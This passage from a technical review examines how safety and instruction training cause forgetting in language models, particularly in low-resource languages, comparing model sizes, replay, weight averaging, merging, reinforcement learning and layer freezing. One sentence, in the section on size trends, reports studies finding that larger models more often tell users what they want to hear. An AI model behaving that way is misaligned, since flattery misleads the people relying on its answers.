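| 1.1 billion | 27.2 → 23.8 | 36.8 → 27.3 | 81% |
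| 1.7 billion | 28.7 → 24.5 | 42.7 → 30.1 | 71% |
| 3 billion | 30.0 → 24.3 | 48.3 → 31.4 | 73% |
| 7.1 billion | 33.1 → 25.6 | 48.8 → 33.1 | 66% |

On MMLU, every model ended close to chance, so the models that started higher had more points to lose. RACE is more informative because the models stayed above chance. The largest model lost more points on RACE than the smallest, but after correcting for guessing, the larger models lost a slightly smaller share of their original scores. The paper's explanation therefore holds up on both tests. Its reasoning scores are harder to correct for guessing because they average six tests with different chance levels.

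Forgetting also differed between two models of the same size. LLaMA 7B fell from 37.3% to 24.1% on MMLU. Alpaca 7B, which is LLaMA after general instruction tuning, started only two points higher and fell to 29.9%.

Other results are harder to explain with starting scores. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that larger models forgot more, consistently across a wide range of sizes. In *RL's Razor* (2025), doing well on a new set of science questions required models of every size to give up about the same amount of their earlier ability.

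In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven instruction-tuned models with 4 to 80 billion parameters on legal and medical data, and found no consistent link between size and forgetting. After legal training, their largest model, Qwen 3 Next 80B, scored 0.4% higher on an English knowledge test but 16.4% lower on multilingual tests, a loss the English test alone would have missed.

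### Formulas for forgetting

Two studies have tried to predict forgetting with a formula. Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, used a single model, Llama 2 7B Chat, and trained it with LoRA on either instructions or recent news articles. To measure forgetting, Kalajdzievski checked how well the fine-tuned model predicted the tokens that the original model would have chosen on Wikipedia text. The result was close to a straight line:

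F = s − c·L

F is forgetting and L is the loss on the new data. The constant c was 1.73 for the instructions and 1.06 for the news, so forgetting rose by about 0.17 for each 0.1 drop in the loss on the instructions. Training more LoRA weights, or training for longer, increased forgetting mainly because the model learned more.

Kalajdzievski concludes that larger models forget more because they learn new data better. But the experiments used only one model size, and the parameter count in the study's formulas is the number of weights that LoRA trains. The study also counts every change from the original model as forgetting, even when the new answer is better. In one check, a third of the model's answers to a set of reasoning questions changed, while its accuracy fell only from 54.1% to 52.0%. Post-training is meant to change how a model answers, so this measure would overstate how much ability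 the model loses.

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, did vary model size. They pretrained five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on up to 30 million tokens from each of 12 kinds of text. In some runs they replayed pretraining text, as up to 5% of the mix. The loss on pretraining text after fine-tuning followed the formula

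L = L₀ + A·D^β / ((1 + B·p)·N)^α + E

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for scientific papers |
|---|---|---|
| L₀ | Loss on pretraining text before fine-tuning | Depends on the model |
| D | Number of different fine-tuning tokens | Chosen by the developer |
| N | Number of parameters | Chosen by the developer |
| p | Share of the mix that is replayed pretraining text | Chosen by the developer |
| A | Overall scale of forgetting | 1,523 |
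| β | How quickly forgetting grows with more fine-tuning data | 0.30 |
| α | How quickly forgetting shrinks with more parameters | 0.74 |
| B | How effective replay is | 544 |
| E | Rise in loss that doesn't depend on size or data | 0.06 |

Suppose a developer fine-tunes the smallest model on 30 million tokens of scientific papers without replay. D^β is about 175 and N^α is about 430,000, so the middle term is 1,523 × 175 / 430,000, or 0.62. Adding E gives a total rise in loss of 0.68. For the largest model, N^α is about 5.5 million, so the middle term shrinks to 0.05 and the total to 0.11.

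If the developer replaces 1% of the mix with pretraining text, the factor 1 + B·p becomes 6.44, which reduces forgetting as much as making the model 6.4 times as large. For the smallest model, the total rise falls from 0.68 to 0.22.

Bethune and colleagues suggest that small models have to divide their capacity between the old and new text, while large ones have room for both. A rough estimate makes this plausible for the smallest model. By the study's formula, its loss on the scientific papers would still be about 3 bits per token after fine-tuning. To memorise the papers fully, it would have to store about 90 million more bits, which is more than half of its capacity at the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured. Memorising them would take less than 2% of the largest model's capacity.

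But the effect of replay points to overwriting. In the smallest model, 1% replay removed about two-thirds of the predicted rise in loss on the old text. It barely changed the loss on the new text, and in some runs even lowered it. If the model had no room for both, protecting the old text should have made it worse at the new text, so a lack of room can't have caused the part of the rise that replay removed.

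The size comparison has other weaknesses. Pretraining used roughly 100 tokens of text per parameter, so the larger models were also trained on more text. The two largest were fine-tuned at less than a third of the others' learning rate. The lower rate probably doesn't explain the trend, since a formula fitted only to the three smaller models, which shared a learning rate, predicted the larger models' losses to within 0.83% on average.

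The term E accounts for more than half of the predicted rise in the largest model. Bethune and colleagues attribute E to the learning rate, which was higher in fine-tuning than at the end of pretraining and so undid some of the progress made there. Further training on pretraining text at that rate would have a similar effect. Very little of the largest model's loss is therefore forgetting caused by the new text.

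### Comparing models at equal safety

Neither formula includes how safe a model becomes. Suppose a small and a large model each lose two points in the same safety training, but afterwards the small one still answers 10% of harmful requests and the large one only 1%. The small model would need more training to become as safe as the large one and would probably lose more ability in the process, so the equal losses would understate its alignment tax.

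Canale therefore defines the tax as the ability a model loses in reaching a fixed safety target. A researcher would choose a safety test and a maximum rate of harmful answers, train each model until it met the target, and then compare the losses. The researcher could measure each loss as the drop in test scores or as the training compute needed to make up for that drop.

After the same balanced training, the smaller of the Llama models that relearned to refuse was still less safe in low-resource languages than the larger one. If it had been trained to equal safety, its alignment tax might have been larger than the one Krasnodębska and colleagues measured.

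Canale also lists published size trends for different kinds of risk. For the alignment tax, the list includes findings by Askell, Bai and their colleagues that the tax fell as models grew, and no study in which it rose. It also includes an exception from Askell and colleagues' study, in which the tax from the prompt didn't depend on size on a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The list leaves out general studies of forgetting, such as Luo and colleagues', and most of its comparisons cover only two to five sizes of one model family.

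Other behaviours in the list follow different trends. Several studies found that larger models are more likely to tell users what they want to hear, while others found that they judge their own certainty better. As models grow, the training needed to reach a fixed target and the ability lost in the process could therefore increase for one behaviour and decrease for another. Canale found no study that directly measured the effort needed to hold a fixed safety target as models grow.

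Small models can mislead in both directions. Bai and colleagues warn that alignment research on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones, which lost no performance from alignment training on most of their tests. Canale proves that a curve fitted to small models can also underestimate how total effort grows with model size. This happens when the effort is a sum of terms that each grow as a different power of model size, because the fastest-growing term eventually dominates.

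### What else changes with size

A comparison at equal safety still wouldn't isolate capacity. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, give an approximate formula for the rise in loss on old text when fine-tuning changes the weights slightly:

rise in loss ≈ ½ · d² · κ

Here d is the distance the weights move, and κ is the curvature, which measures how quickly the old loss rises in that direction. Halving the distance cuts forgetting to a quarter. Capacity doesn't appear in the formula, though a lack of it could increase either factor.

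Larger models may forget less because, as Luo and colleagues suggest, they might need smaller weight changes to learn a new task. This seems reasonable, since a larger model can often do part of the task already.

The distance also depends on the learning rate. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, trained Qwen2.5 7B to use software tools. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, the model scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but averaged 9.27 points higher on other abilities. In a similar experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, one setting produced a larger gain on the new task than an earlier recipe had, with essentially no loss elsewhere. The amount a model learns therefore doesn't determine how much it forgets. Kalajdzievski's straight line suggests that it does, but those runs varied only the number of trained weights and the number of steps.

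The learning rate may also explain why studies of model size disagree. Luo and colleagues used the same rate for every size of BLOOMZ, and Thede and colleagues used one training configuration for all seven models. A rate that suits one size may cause unnecessary forgetting at another. Tuning the rate separately for each size, based on both learning and forgetting, would make the comparison fairer.

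A larger model may also favor correct answers more strongly before fine-tuning starts. If it rates Dodoma much more likely than Dar es Salaam to be Tanzania's capital, training can shrink that gap without changing the answer. The same shift would produce an error in a smaller model that started with a narrow gap. Chen and Jumelet's results fit this, since the sentence pairs that models stopped getting right were mostly ones on which the base model had only a weak preference. A direct test would compare small and large models on answers that both had given with equal confidence before fine-tuning.

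The effect of model size is also hard to separate from the effect of pretraining data. Askell and colleagues trained every model on 400 billion tokens, or about 31,000 per parameter for the smallest and 8 for the largest, so their small models were far more heavily trained for their size. Bethune and colleagues avoided this by giving larger models more text, but a model trained on more text also encounters each rare fact more often and may learn it more firmly, so their design can't separate the two effects either.

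### More training at the same size

Training a model of fixed size for longer is a better test of whether a full model forgets more. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) did this in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, using versions of OLMo-1B saved at different points in pretraining. They instruction-tuned each version with the learning rate that gave the best instruction following. The base model kept improving with more pretraining, but after instruction tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on science questions.

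This decline did not appear in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. This could be because it had more capacity, but it had also been trained on only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 2,300 to 3,000 for the smaller model.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, the smaller model would have reached its memorisation limit within the first few billion tokens. Training it from 2.3 to 3 trillion tokens could therefore only have changed what it stored and how compactly. This complicates the obvious explanation, which is that a model with limited capacity has to give up more to fit something new when it fits its pretraining text better.

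Springer and colleagues also added random noise to the weights of small models with 15 to 90 million parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer. New knowledge can't have competed with the old here, because noise contains nothing to learn. But a model that has learned more may still be more fragile because it has fewer spare weights. In that case, limited capacity would make overwriting worse even without direct competition.

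They explain the growing fragility with a simplified two-layer network that learns features of its data one at a time, from strongest to weakest. If noise of size γ then hits the weights, learning one more feature of strength σ changes the final loss by at least

(2nγ² − σ)·σ

where n is the number of dimensions. Learning the feature removes σ² of error, but it also gives the noise something new to damage, which adds 2nγ²σ. Once the remaining features are weaker than 2nγ², further pretraining makes the noisy model worse.

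The weakest features suffer the most damage relative to what the model gained by learning them. If a model's knowledge of low-resource languages consists mainly of weak features, that would help explain why ability in those languages falls by the largest proportion. The theory doesn't test that link, and real language models are far more complicated.

How pretraining ends also seems to matter. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned versions of SmolLM3 saved during pretraining. Its developers had kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it at the end. Forgetting rose suddenly when the rate began to fall. At the same point, the model became sharper, meaning that small changes to its weights had a larger effect on its predictions. If the model had forgotten more only because additional text was using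 up its capacity, we would expect a gradual rise.

The evidence isn't conclusive. Models usually improve quickly when the learning rate falls, so SmolLM3 may also have stored more knowledge during that phase. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't proved the falling rate causes the sharpness. It also can't be the only cause of fragility, since Springer and colleagues lowered the rate to zero in all their small models and still found more fragility after longer training. However, *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) supports the connection. Models whose learning rate fell became two to three times as sharp as those with a constant rate, and tended to score lower after fine-tuning.

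Watts and colleagues come closest to distinguishing forgetting caused by fragile weights from forgetting caused by a lack of spare capacity. They trained two 60-million-parameter models on the same 192 billion tokens, one with a standard method and the other with a method that favours weights that tolerate small changes. After both were fine-tuned to the same loss on computer code, loss on pretraining text had risen by about 0.5 in the standard model and about 0.1 in the other. The second method still led to less forgetting among models that had predicted pretraining text equally well before fine-tuning.

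If forgetting depended only on how full a model is, two models of the same size with equal loss should forget similar amounts, though equal loss doesn't prove that they store the same knowledge. The method also helped a larger model, OLMo 2 1B. Using it for a final 50 billion tokens of pretraining reduced forgetting after maths training by 31%.

Models can still run out of capacity in extreme cases, as in the tiny, heavily pretrained model that Marek and colleagues fine-tuned on Spanish. For most of the models described here, how far the weights move and how fragile they are explain the results at least as well as limited capacity does.

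### Size comparisons in many languages

In Gemma 3, the grammar loss halved between 1 and 27 billion parameters. Competition for capacity could explain this, but so could firmer knowledge or smaller weight changes in the larger model. Differences between model families can outweigh size, since the largest Gemma 4 model lost far more than the smallest Qwen 3.5 model. The two Llama models that relearned to refuse lost almost the same number of exam points in low-resource languages, though they weren't equally safe. Liu and Niehues found that fine-tuning on translation caused less forgetting in Qwen2.5 7B than in the 0.5-billion-parameter version for every language pair they compared. The ATLAS law predicts that adding languages in pretraining does less harm in larger models, but it doesn't cover how later instruction or safety training affects those languages.

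## Can the loss be prevented without a larger model?

If a different training recipe teaches a model that is no larger the same new behaviour with less loss of multilingual ability, limited capacity can't explain the part of the loss that was avoided. As with comparisons between model sizes, the new behaviour has to be equally strong in both models. If every recipe tried gains new behaviour only by losing old ability, capacity remains a possible cause, although a better recipe may still be found.

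Self-distillation for safety, a more multilingual tuning mix and replay of pretraining text have already reduced losses without a larger model.

### Replaying pretraining text during RLHF

OpenAI used replay to build InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. As *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes, plain RLHF lowered scores on several public tests, including French-to-English translation. The researchers therefore added a term for ordinary text to what the training maximises:

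E[ r(x, y) − β·log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ] + γ·E[ log π(z) ]

Here x is a user's prompt, y is the model's answer and r is the reward. π is the model in training, and π₀ is the model before reinforcement learning. The β term penalises answers that have become much more probable than they were in π₀. The last term rewards the model for predicting z, a passage drawn at random from GPT-3's pretraining data. The researchers set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8. They used eight pretraining passages for every answer, which doubled the training time.

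The table compares GPT-3 with RLHF models trained with and without replay. The translation prompts included 15 worked examples. The last column shows how often answers to a set of trick questions were both true and informative.

| Parameters | Translation (BLEU): GPT-3 / RLHF / RLHF with replay | True and informative: GPT-3 / RLHF / RLHF with replay |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 31.4 / 21.7 / 27.7 | 19% / 52% / 29% |
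| 6 billion | 35.5 / 30.0 / 33.6 | 19% / 57% / 46% |
| 175 billion | 39.9 / 26.6 / 36.8 | 25% / 75% / 69% |

Without replay, the largest model lost the most translation performance, which is hard to explain by a lack of capacity. Replay removed 76% of its loss and 62% of the smallest model's. Adding replay hardly changed which answers people preferred, so most of the largest model's loss could be avoided without a larger model.

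Replay erased 72% of the smallest model's gain from RLHF on the trick questions, compared with 13% of the largest model's. Competition for capacity would produce this pattern, but the researchers used the same γ at every size, and it may have been too high for the smallest model. With two other prompts, the smallest model again lost the most, while the results for the larger ones were inconsistent.

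Raising β instead of adding replay did not prevent the loss. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, scores on two reading tests still fell at a hundred times the usual β, and the reward dropped sharply. One likely reason is that the penalty applies only to answers to users' prompts, while replay covers the much wider range of text that GPT-3 learned from.

InstructGPT's training data was over 96% English, and French was the only other language in the before-and-after tests. The researchers noticed that the finished model often answered in English to instructions in other languages. Replaying mostly English text would do little to prevent this.

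### Averaging the weights before and after RLHF

A developer can also train a model as usual and then undo part of the change. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), Lin, Lin and colleagues first instruction-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B. Then, in each round, the model wrote several answers to each prompt, and they trained it on the answer that a reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, the model kept getting worse at translation and reading comprehension. Its performance on common sense improved at first, then fell too.

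They then combined the weights from before this training, θ₀, with the weights after it, θ:

θ_α = (1 − α)·θ₀ + α·θ

If a weight went from 0.50 to 0.60 and α is 0.2, the averaged model uses 0.52. Setting α to 0 gives the old model, and setting it to 1 gives the new one. Values in between give models with some reward and some retained ability, which together form a trade-off curve.

At equal reward, averaging retained more ability than nearly all the alternatives, which included stopping early, penalising changes to the weights and using LoRA. The extra losses under those methods therefore didn't come from a lack of model capacity. But even with averaging, ability falls as reward rises, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that some of the alignment tax remains.

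They recommend an α of about 0.2, which undoes 80% of the change in the weights. They also tried giving the early, middle and late layers different values of α. With an average α of 0.2, this raised the win rate of Zephyr-7B-β, a chat model trained with DPO, from 8.1% to 9.3% against GPT-4. The model's French-to-English score rose from 36.6 to 37.2 and its reading score from 37.5 to 38.9. Most of the change in the weights was evidently unnecessary for the new behaviour.

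Why would averaging help both? Lin and colleagues analyse a simplified classifier in which each of two models relies on n features, n₀ of them in common, and each feature fails with probability p. They compare the benefit of averaging when the two tasks are similar with the benefit when they are unrelated. The difference is

F( √2·(1 − p)·n / √(n + n₀) ) − F( (1 − p)·√n )

where F is a function that rises with its input. If the models use the same features, n₀ equals n and the difference is zero. If they share none, the first input becomes (1 − p)·√(2n), as though the averaged model had twice as many features. Averaging can thus combine what two models learned without adding parameters, as long as the tasks have enough in common. This may be truest of the early layers, since averaging only those raised both reward and test scores.

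Replay beat averaging here only on reading comprehension, and did worse on common sense and translation. Even with four times as much replayed text as RLHF data, the replay covered about 0.03% of the pretraining data, so it may have missed many abilities. A language with little text would be especially easy to miss, but the study tested only English and French.

### Merging a safety model with a general one

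Averaging also works on two models trained differently. In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned one copy of Aya 23 8B on safety data in six languages and another on general instructions. They merged the two and compared the merged model with a single model trained on a mixture containing 15% safety data. Their best-balanced method, SLERP, moves from one set of weights to the other along an arc instead of a straight line.

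The table shows results after DPO. The win rate is the share of 200 general prompts on which GPT-4 preferred a model's answer to the original Aya model's.

| Language | Fall in harmful answers: mixed data / merged models | Win rate: mixed data / merged models |
|---|---|---|
| English | 68.8% / 56.1% | 74.0% / 81.0% |
| Hindi | 42.7% / 61.1% | 61.0% / 69.0% |
| Arabic | 57.9% / 61.8% | 71.5% / 79.5% |
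| French | 42.2% / 55.4% | 73.0% / 77.5% |
| Spanish | 54.9% / 49.6% | 78.0% / 84.0% |
| Russian | 58.1% / 62.9% | 68.5% / 77.5% |

In Hindi, Arabic, French and Russian, the merged model was both safer and more helpful than the mixed one, so model size can't explain the mixed model's weaker results there. In English and Spanish, the merged model was more helpful but less safe, so the comparison doesn't rule out a capacity limit in those languages.

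Safety and general performance may not have conflicted much. DPO on safety data alone produced an average win rate of 75.0%, compared with 70.7% on general data alone. With supervised training, safety data produced 64.8% and general data 70.0%, so the apparent drop in performance from safety data depended on the training method.

Aakanksha and colleagues also merged models trained on one language each. A merge of all six was safer and more helpful than one model trained on all six languages together, but its win rate was about 6 points lower than that of a merge of just English, French and Spanish. This gap may not be due to crowding, because weight changes from separate training runs can interfere with each other even in a model with spare capacity.

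None of the six languages is low-resource. A win rate measures which answer a judge prefers, so it could miss a loss of factual knowledge or grammatical accuracy.

### Learning from the model's own answers

Unlike supervised tuning, on-policy reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers. *RL's Razor* compares the two on maths, science questions and tool use, across dozens of training runs of Qwen2.5 3B. The reinforcement learning method was GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each question and makes the better ones more likely. At the same score on the new task, GRPO left older abilities almost unchanged, while supervised tuning damaged them. In maths, even small gains from supervised tuning came with a sharp loss of older abilities.

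To find out what predicts forgetting, the researchers ran a much smaller test. They trained an image network on pictures of clothing and handwritten digits, then fine-tuned it to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image. They measured forgetting on the clothing images.

The best predictor was how far the network's answers on the new task had drifted from its original ones. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

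KL = average over prompts x of Σ_y π₀(y|x)·log( π₀(y|x) / π(y|x) )

π₀(y|x) is the probability of answer y before fine-tuning and π(y|x) is the probability after it. If nothing changes, the result is 0. This measure explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the image network and 71% in the language models. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58% in the image network. That doesn't rule out overwriting, because a small change can do great damage where the network is fragile.

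Suppose the network sees a handwritten 4 and gives "4" a probability of 50%, "8" a probability of 10% and the odd digits a combined 40%. Reinforcement learning only has to remove the odd digits. It can keep the five-to-one ratio between "4" and "8", which gives 83% and 17%. If the supervised label is "8", supervised training must move nearly all the probability there. With π and π₀ swapped in the formula, the drift is 0.51 for reinforcement learning and about 2.30 for supervised training. The researchers prove, under simplifying assumptions, that reinforcement learning settles on the solution with the least drift in this swapped sense among those that are fully correct. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) likewise attributes the advantage to sampling from the model itself.

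Supervised tuning can preserve old skills as well as reinforcement learning does if its labels are chosen to minimize drift. When the researchers used such labels, the image network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. The network's size and its accuracy on the new task were the same, so the need to learn the task can't have caused the larger loss. Arbitrary labels do give a network more to learn and might take up more capacity, but the labels create that extra demand, not the new skill. The researchers leave open whether capacity limits help explain why drift does damage.

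*Retaining by Doing* (2025) confirms that GRPO causes less forgetting than supervised tuning but finds a weaker link between forgetting and drift. The correlation was 0.52, so drift explained about 27% of the variation in forgetting. The study estimated drift from only 100 examples, so noise may have weakened the link. In InstructGPT, a much stronger penalty on drift on new prompts failed to restore the lost abilities, which suggests that limiting this drift isn't always enough.

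### Does this hold for languages with little text?

*RL's Razor* tested its language models' older abilities only in English, and none of the new tasks was safety training. In *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B to translate between Tibetan and Chinese. After a short round of supervised training, they rewarded the model for translations close in meaning to a reference. It then scored 47.0 on a Chinese reading test, compared with 41.8 after supervised training on all the data.

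But the model trained with reinforcement learning had also learned less. Its translations scored 0.45 on BLEU, compared with 0.60 for the supervised model's, and the judge, GPT-5.2, preferred the supervised model's translations 59% of the time and the other model's 34%. The learning rate for reinforcement learning was a fortieth of the supervised one. When Zhang and colleagues trained models to write Tibetan headlines, the judge preferred the model trained with reinforcement learning, but the two models were almost equal in Chinese. The study therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning preserves more of an old ability when both models have learned the new task equally well. The old ability it tested was also in Chinese, so it can't show whether a low-resource language would survive.

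*Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (2026) reports no forgetting after GRPO in 39 tests of a dedicated translation system across French, Hindi and Russian. This is weak evidence for an advantage over supervised training, because supervised training caused hardly any forgetting either. The only case counted as forgetting was a 0.75-point drop in Hindi, below the study's own threshold of one point. The comparison of training-set sizes also stopped at 1,000 sentences, and Liu and Niehues saw little forgetting in translation models even with 12,000.

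*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes models fine-tuned to reason in Greek. An early recipe that trained in only one direction left Qwen unable to follow explicit instructions about which language to use. The paper attributes this to the direction of the training, not to lost ability, and traces an apparent loss of common sense to the format of the answers. General ability held steady in two model families, but a third still scored 3.2 points lower in Greek after the researchers fixed the format.

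### Protecting some of the layers

Another approach is to decide in advance which weights may change. Ahuja and Blevins (2026), in *Specializing Without Forgetting*, continued pretraining Gemma 3 4B on text in 32 languages from five families. They trained one model on all the languages and a separate model for each family. In another set of family models, they froze six of the 34 layers, near the middle of the network. The table shows accuracy on a reading comprehension test.

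| Language family | Before | All 32 languages | One family | One family, six layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slavic | 71.9% | 61.9% | 72.6% | 72.7% |
| Germanic | 75.8% | 64.2% | 75.6% | 76.2% |
| Indic | 60.1% | 53.5% | 59.3% | 62.3% |
| Austronesian | 66.8% | 58.7% | 66.1% | 69.8% |
| Romance | 74.8% | 62.5% | 74.6% | 74.8% |

Joint training caused large losses, but the number of languages may not be the reason, because the model trained on all 32 languages also had five times as much text available as each family model. Among the family models, freezing layers helped most in the Indic and Austronesian languages, which include Nepali, Cebuano and Samoan. These models ended above their starting scores even though they had fewer weights to adjust.

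The protection made the frozen models learn slightly less about the new text. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell from an average of 10.19 to 7.30 in the ordinary family models and to 7.56 in the frozen ones. Capacity could explain this small trade-off.

Which layers to protect depends on the task. When Ahuja and Blevins restored the original weights in the same six layers of the jointly trained model, comprehension rose by 5.9 points but translation fell by 3.5. Restoring a slightly earlier group raised comprehension by 4.1 points and translation by 0.75. None of the methods beat the original model on comprehension in related languages absent from the training text. The study covers only continued pretraining, so it doesn't show whether freezing these layers would protect languages during safety training.

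### Recalling facts in twelve languages

*PolyFact* compares post-training methods directly in low-resource languages. It uses LoRA to train two 7-billion-parameter models to answer the same factual questions in 12 languages. The methods include supervised training, DCO, which encourages matching answers across languages, and CM-Align, which uses the model's English behaviour as the guide. The paper also tests a version of GRPO that rewards correct answers and adds a bonus when the answers in all 12 languages are correct.

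The table shows changes in percentage points. The first number in each pair is for nine better-resourced languages, and the second is for Indonesian, Bengali and Swahili. The last column instead shows recall without answer options, first for languages in the training data and then for ten others.

| Model and method | Facts in the training format | Exam knowledge | Recall without options |
|---|---|---|---|
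| OLMo 2, supervised | +4.1 / +3.7 | +0.1 / −1.1 | +1.3 / −0.3 |
| OLMo 2, DCO | +0.9 / +2.0 | +0.7 / −0.6 | +6.3 / +4.0 |
| OLMo 2, CM-Align | +3.1 / +1.1 | −0.4 / −1.5 | +11.8 / +8.9 |
| OLMo 2, GRPO | +2.7 / +1.4 | +0.6 / −0.1 | +8.4 / +5.9 |
| Qwen2.5, supervised | +6.9 / +5.8 | −1.3 / −2.9 | +2.8 / +4.1 |
| Qwen2.5, DCO | +5.2 / +5.8 | −0.4 / −0.5 | −0.6 / +0.1 |
| Qwen2.5, CM-Align | +2.9 / +1.8 | −2.0 / −3.2 | +5.6 / +3.2 |
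| Qwen2.5, GRPO | +5.2 / +3.4 | −0.6 / −2.1 | +9.4 / +8.2 |

Exam scores fell in the low-resource languages under every method, and always by more than in the other languages, but the size of the drop depended on the method. In Qwen, supervised training and DCO both raised factual accuracy in the low-resource languages by 5.8 points, but supervised training lowered exam scores there by 2.9 points and DCO by 0.5. This suggests that the model could learn those facts without the larger loss. However, DCO didn't improve Qwen's recall without answer options, so the two methods didn't teach exactly the same skill. Many of the differences are also small enough to be noise.

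Among OLMo 2's most language-specific neurons, GRPO increased the number tied to English by 38% and reduced the numbers tied to Bengali and Swahili by 36% and 31%. Average factual accuracy in the low-resource languages still rose, so the shift may not mean that English took capacity from them. The selection method also picks the same share of neurons each time, so a gain for English has to appear as a loss elsewhere.

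More multilingual text isn't a safe remedy by itself. The researchers continued Qwen's pretraining on 235.5 million tokens of translated text before any post-training. Factual accuracy fell by 5.2 points in the better-resourced languages and 2.7 in the low-resource ones. Recall without answer options fell by 8.8 points in the trained languages and 12.0 in the others. The researchers suspect that the unusual format, which packed translations of the same passage together, disrupted how the model answers rather than erasing what it knew.
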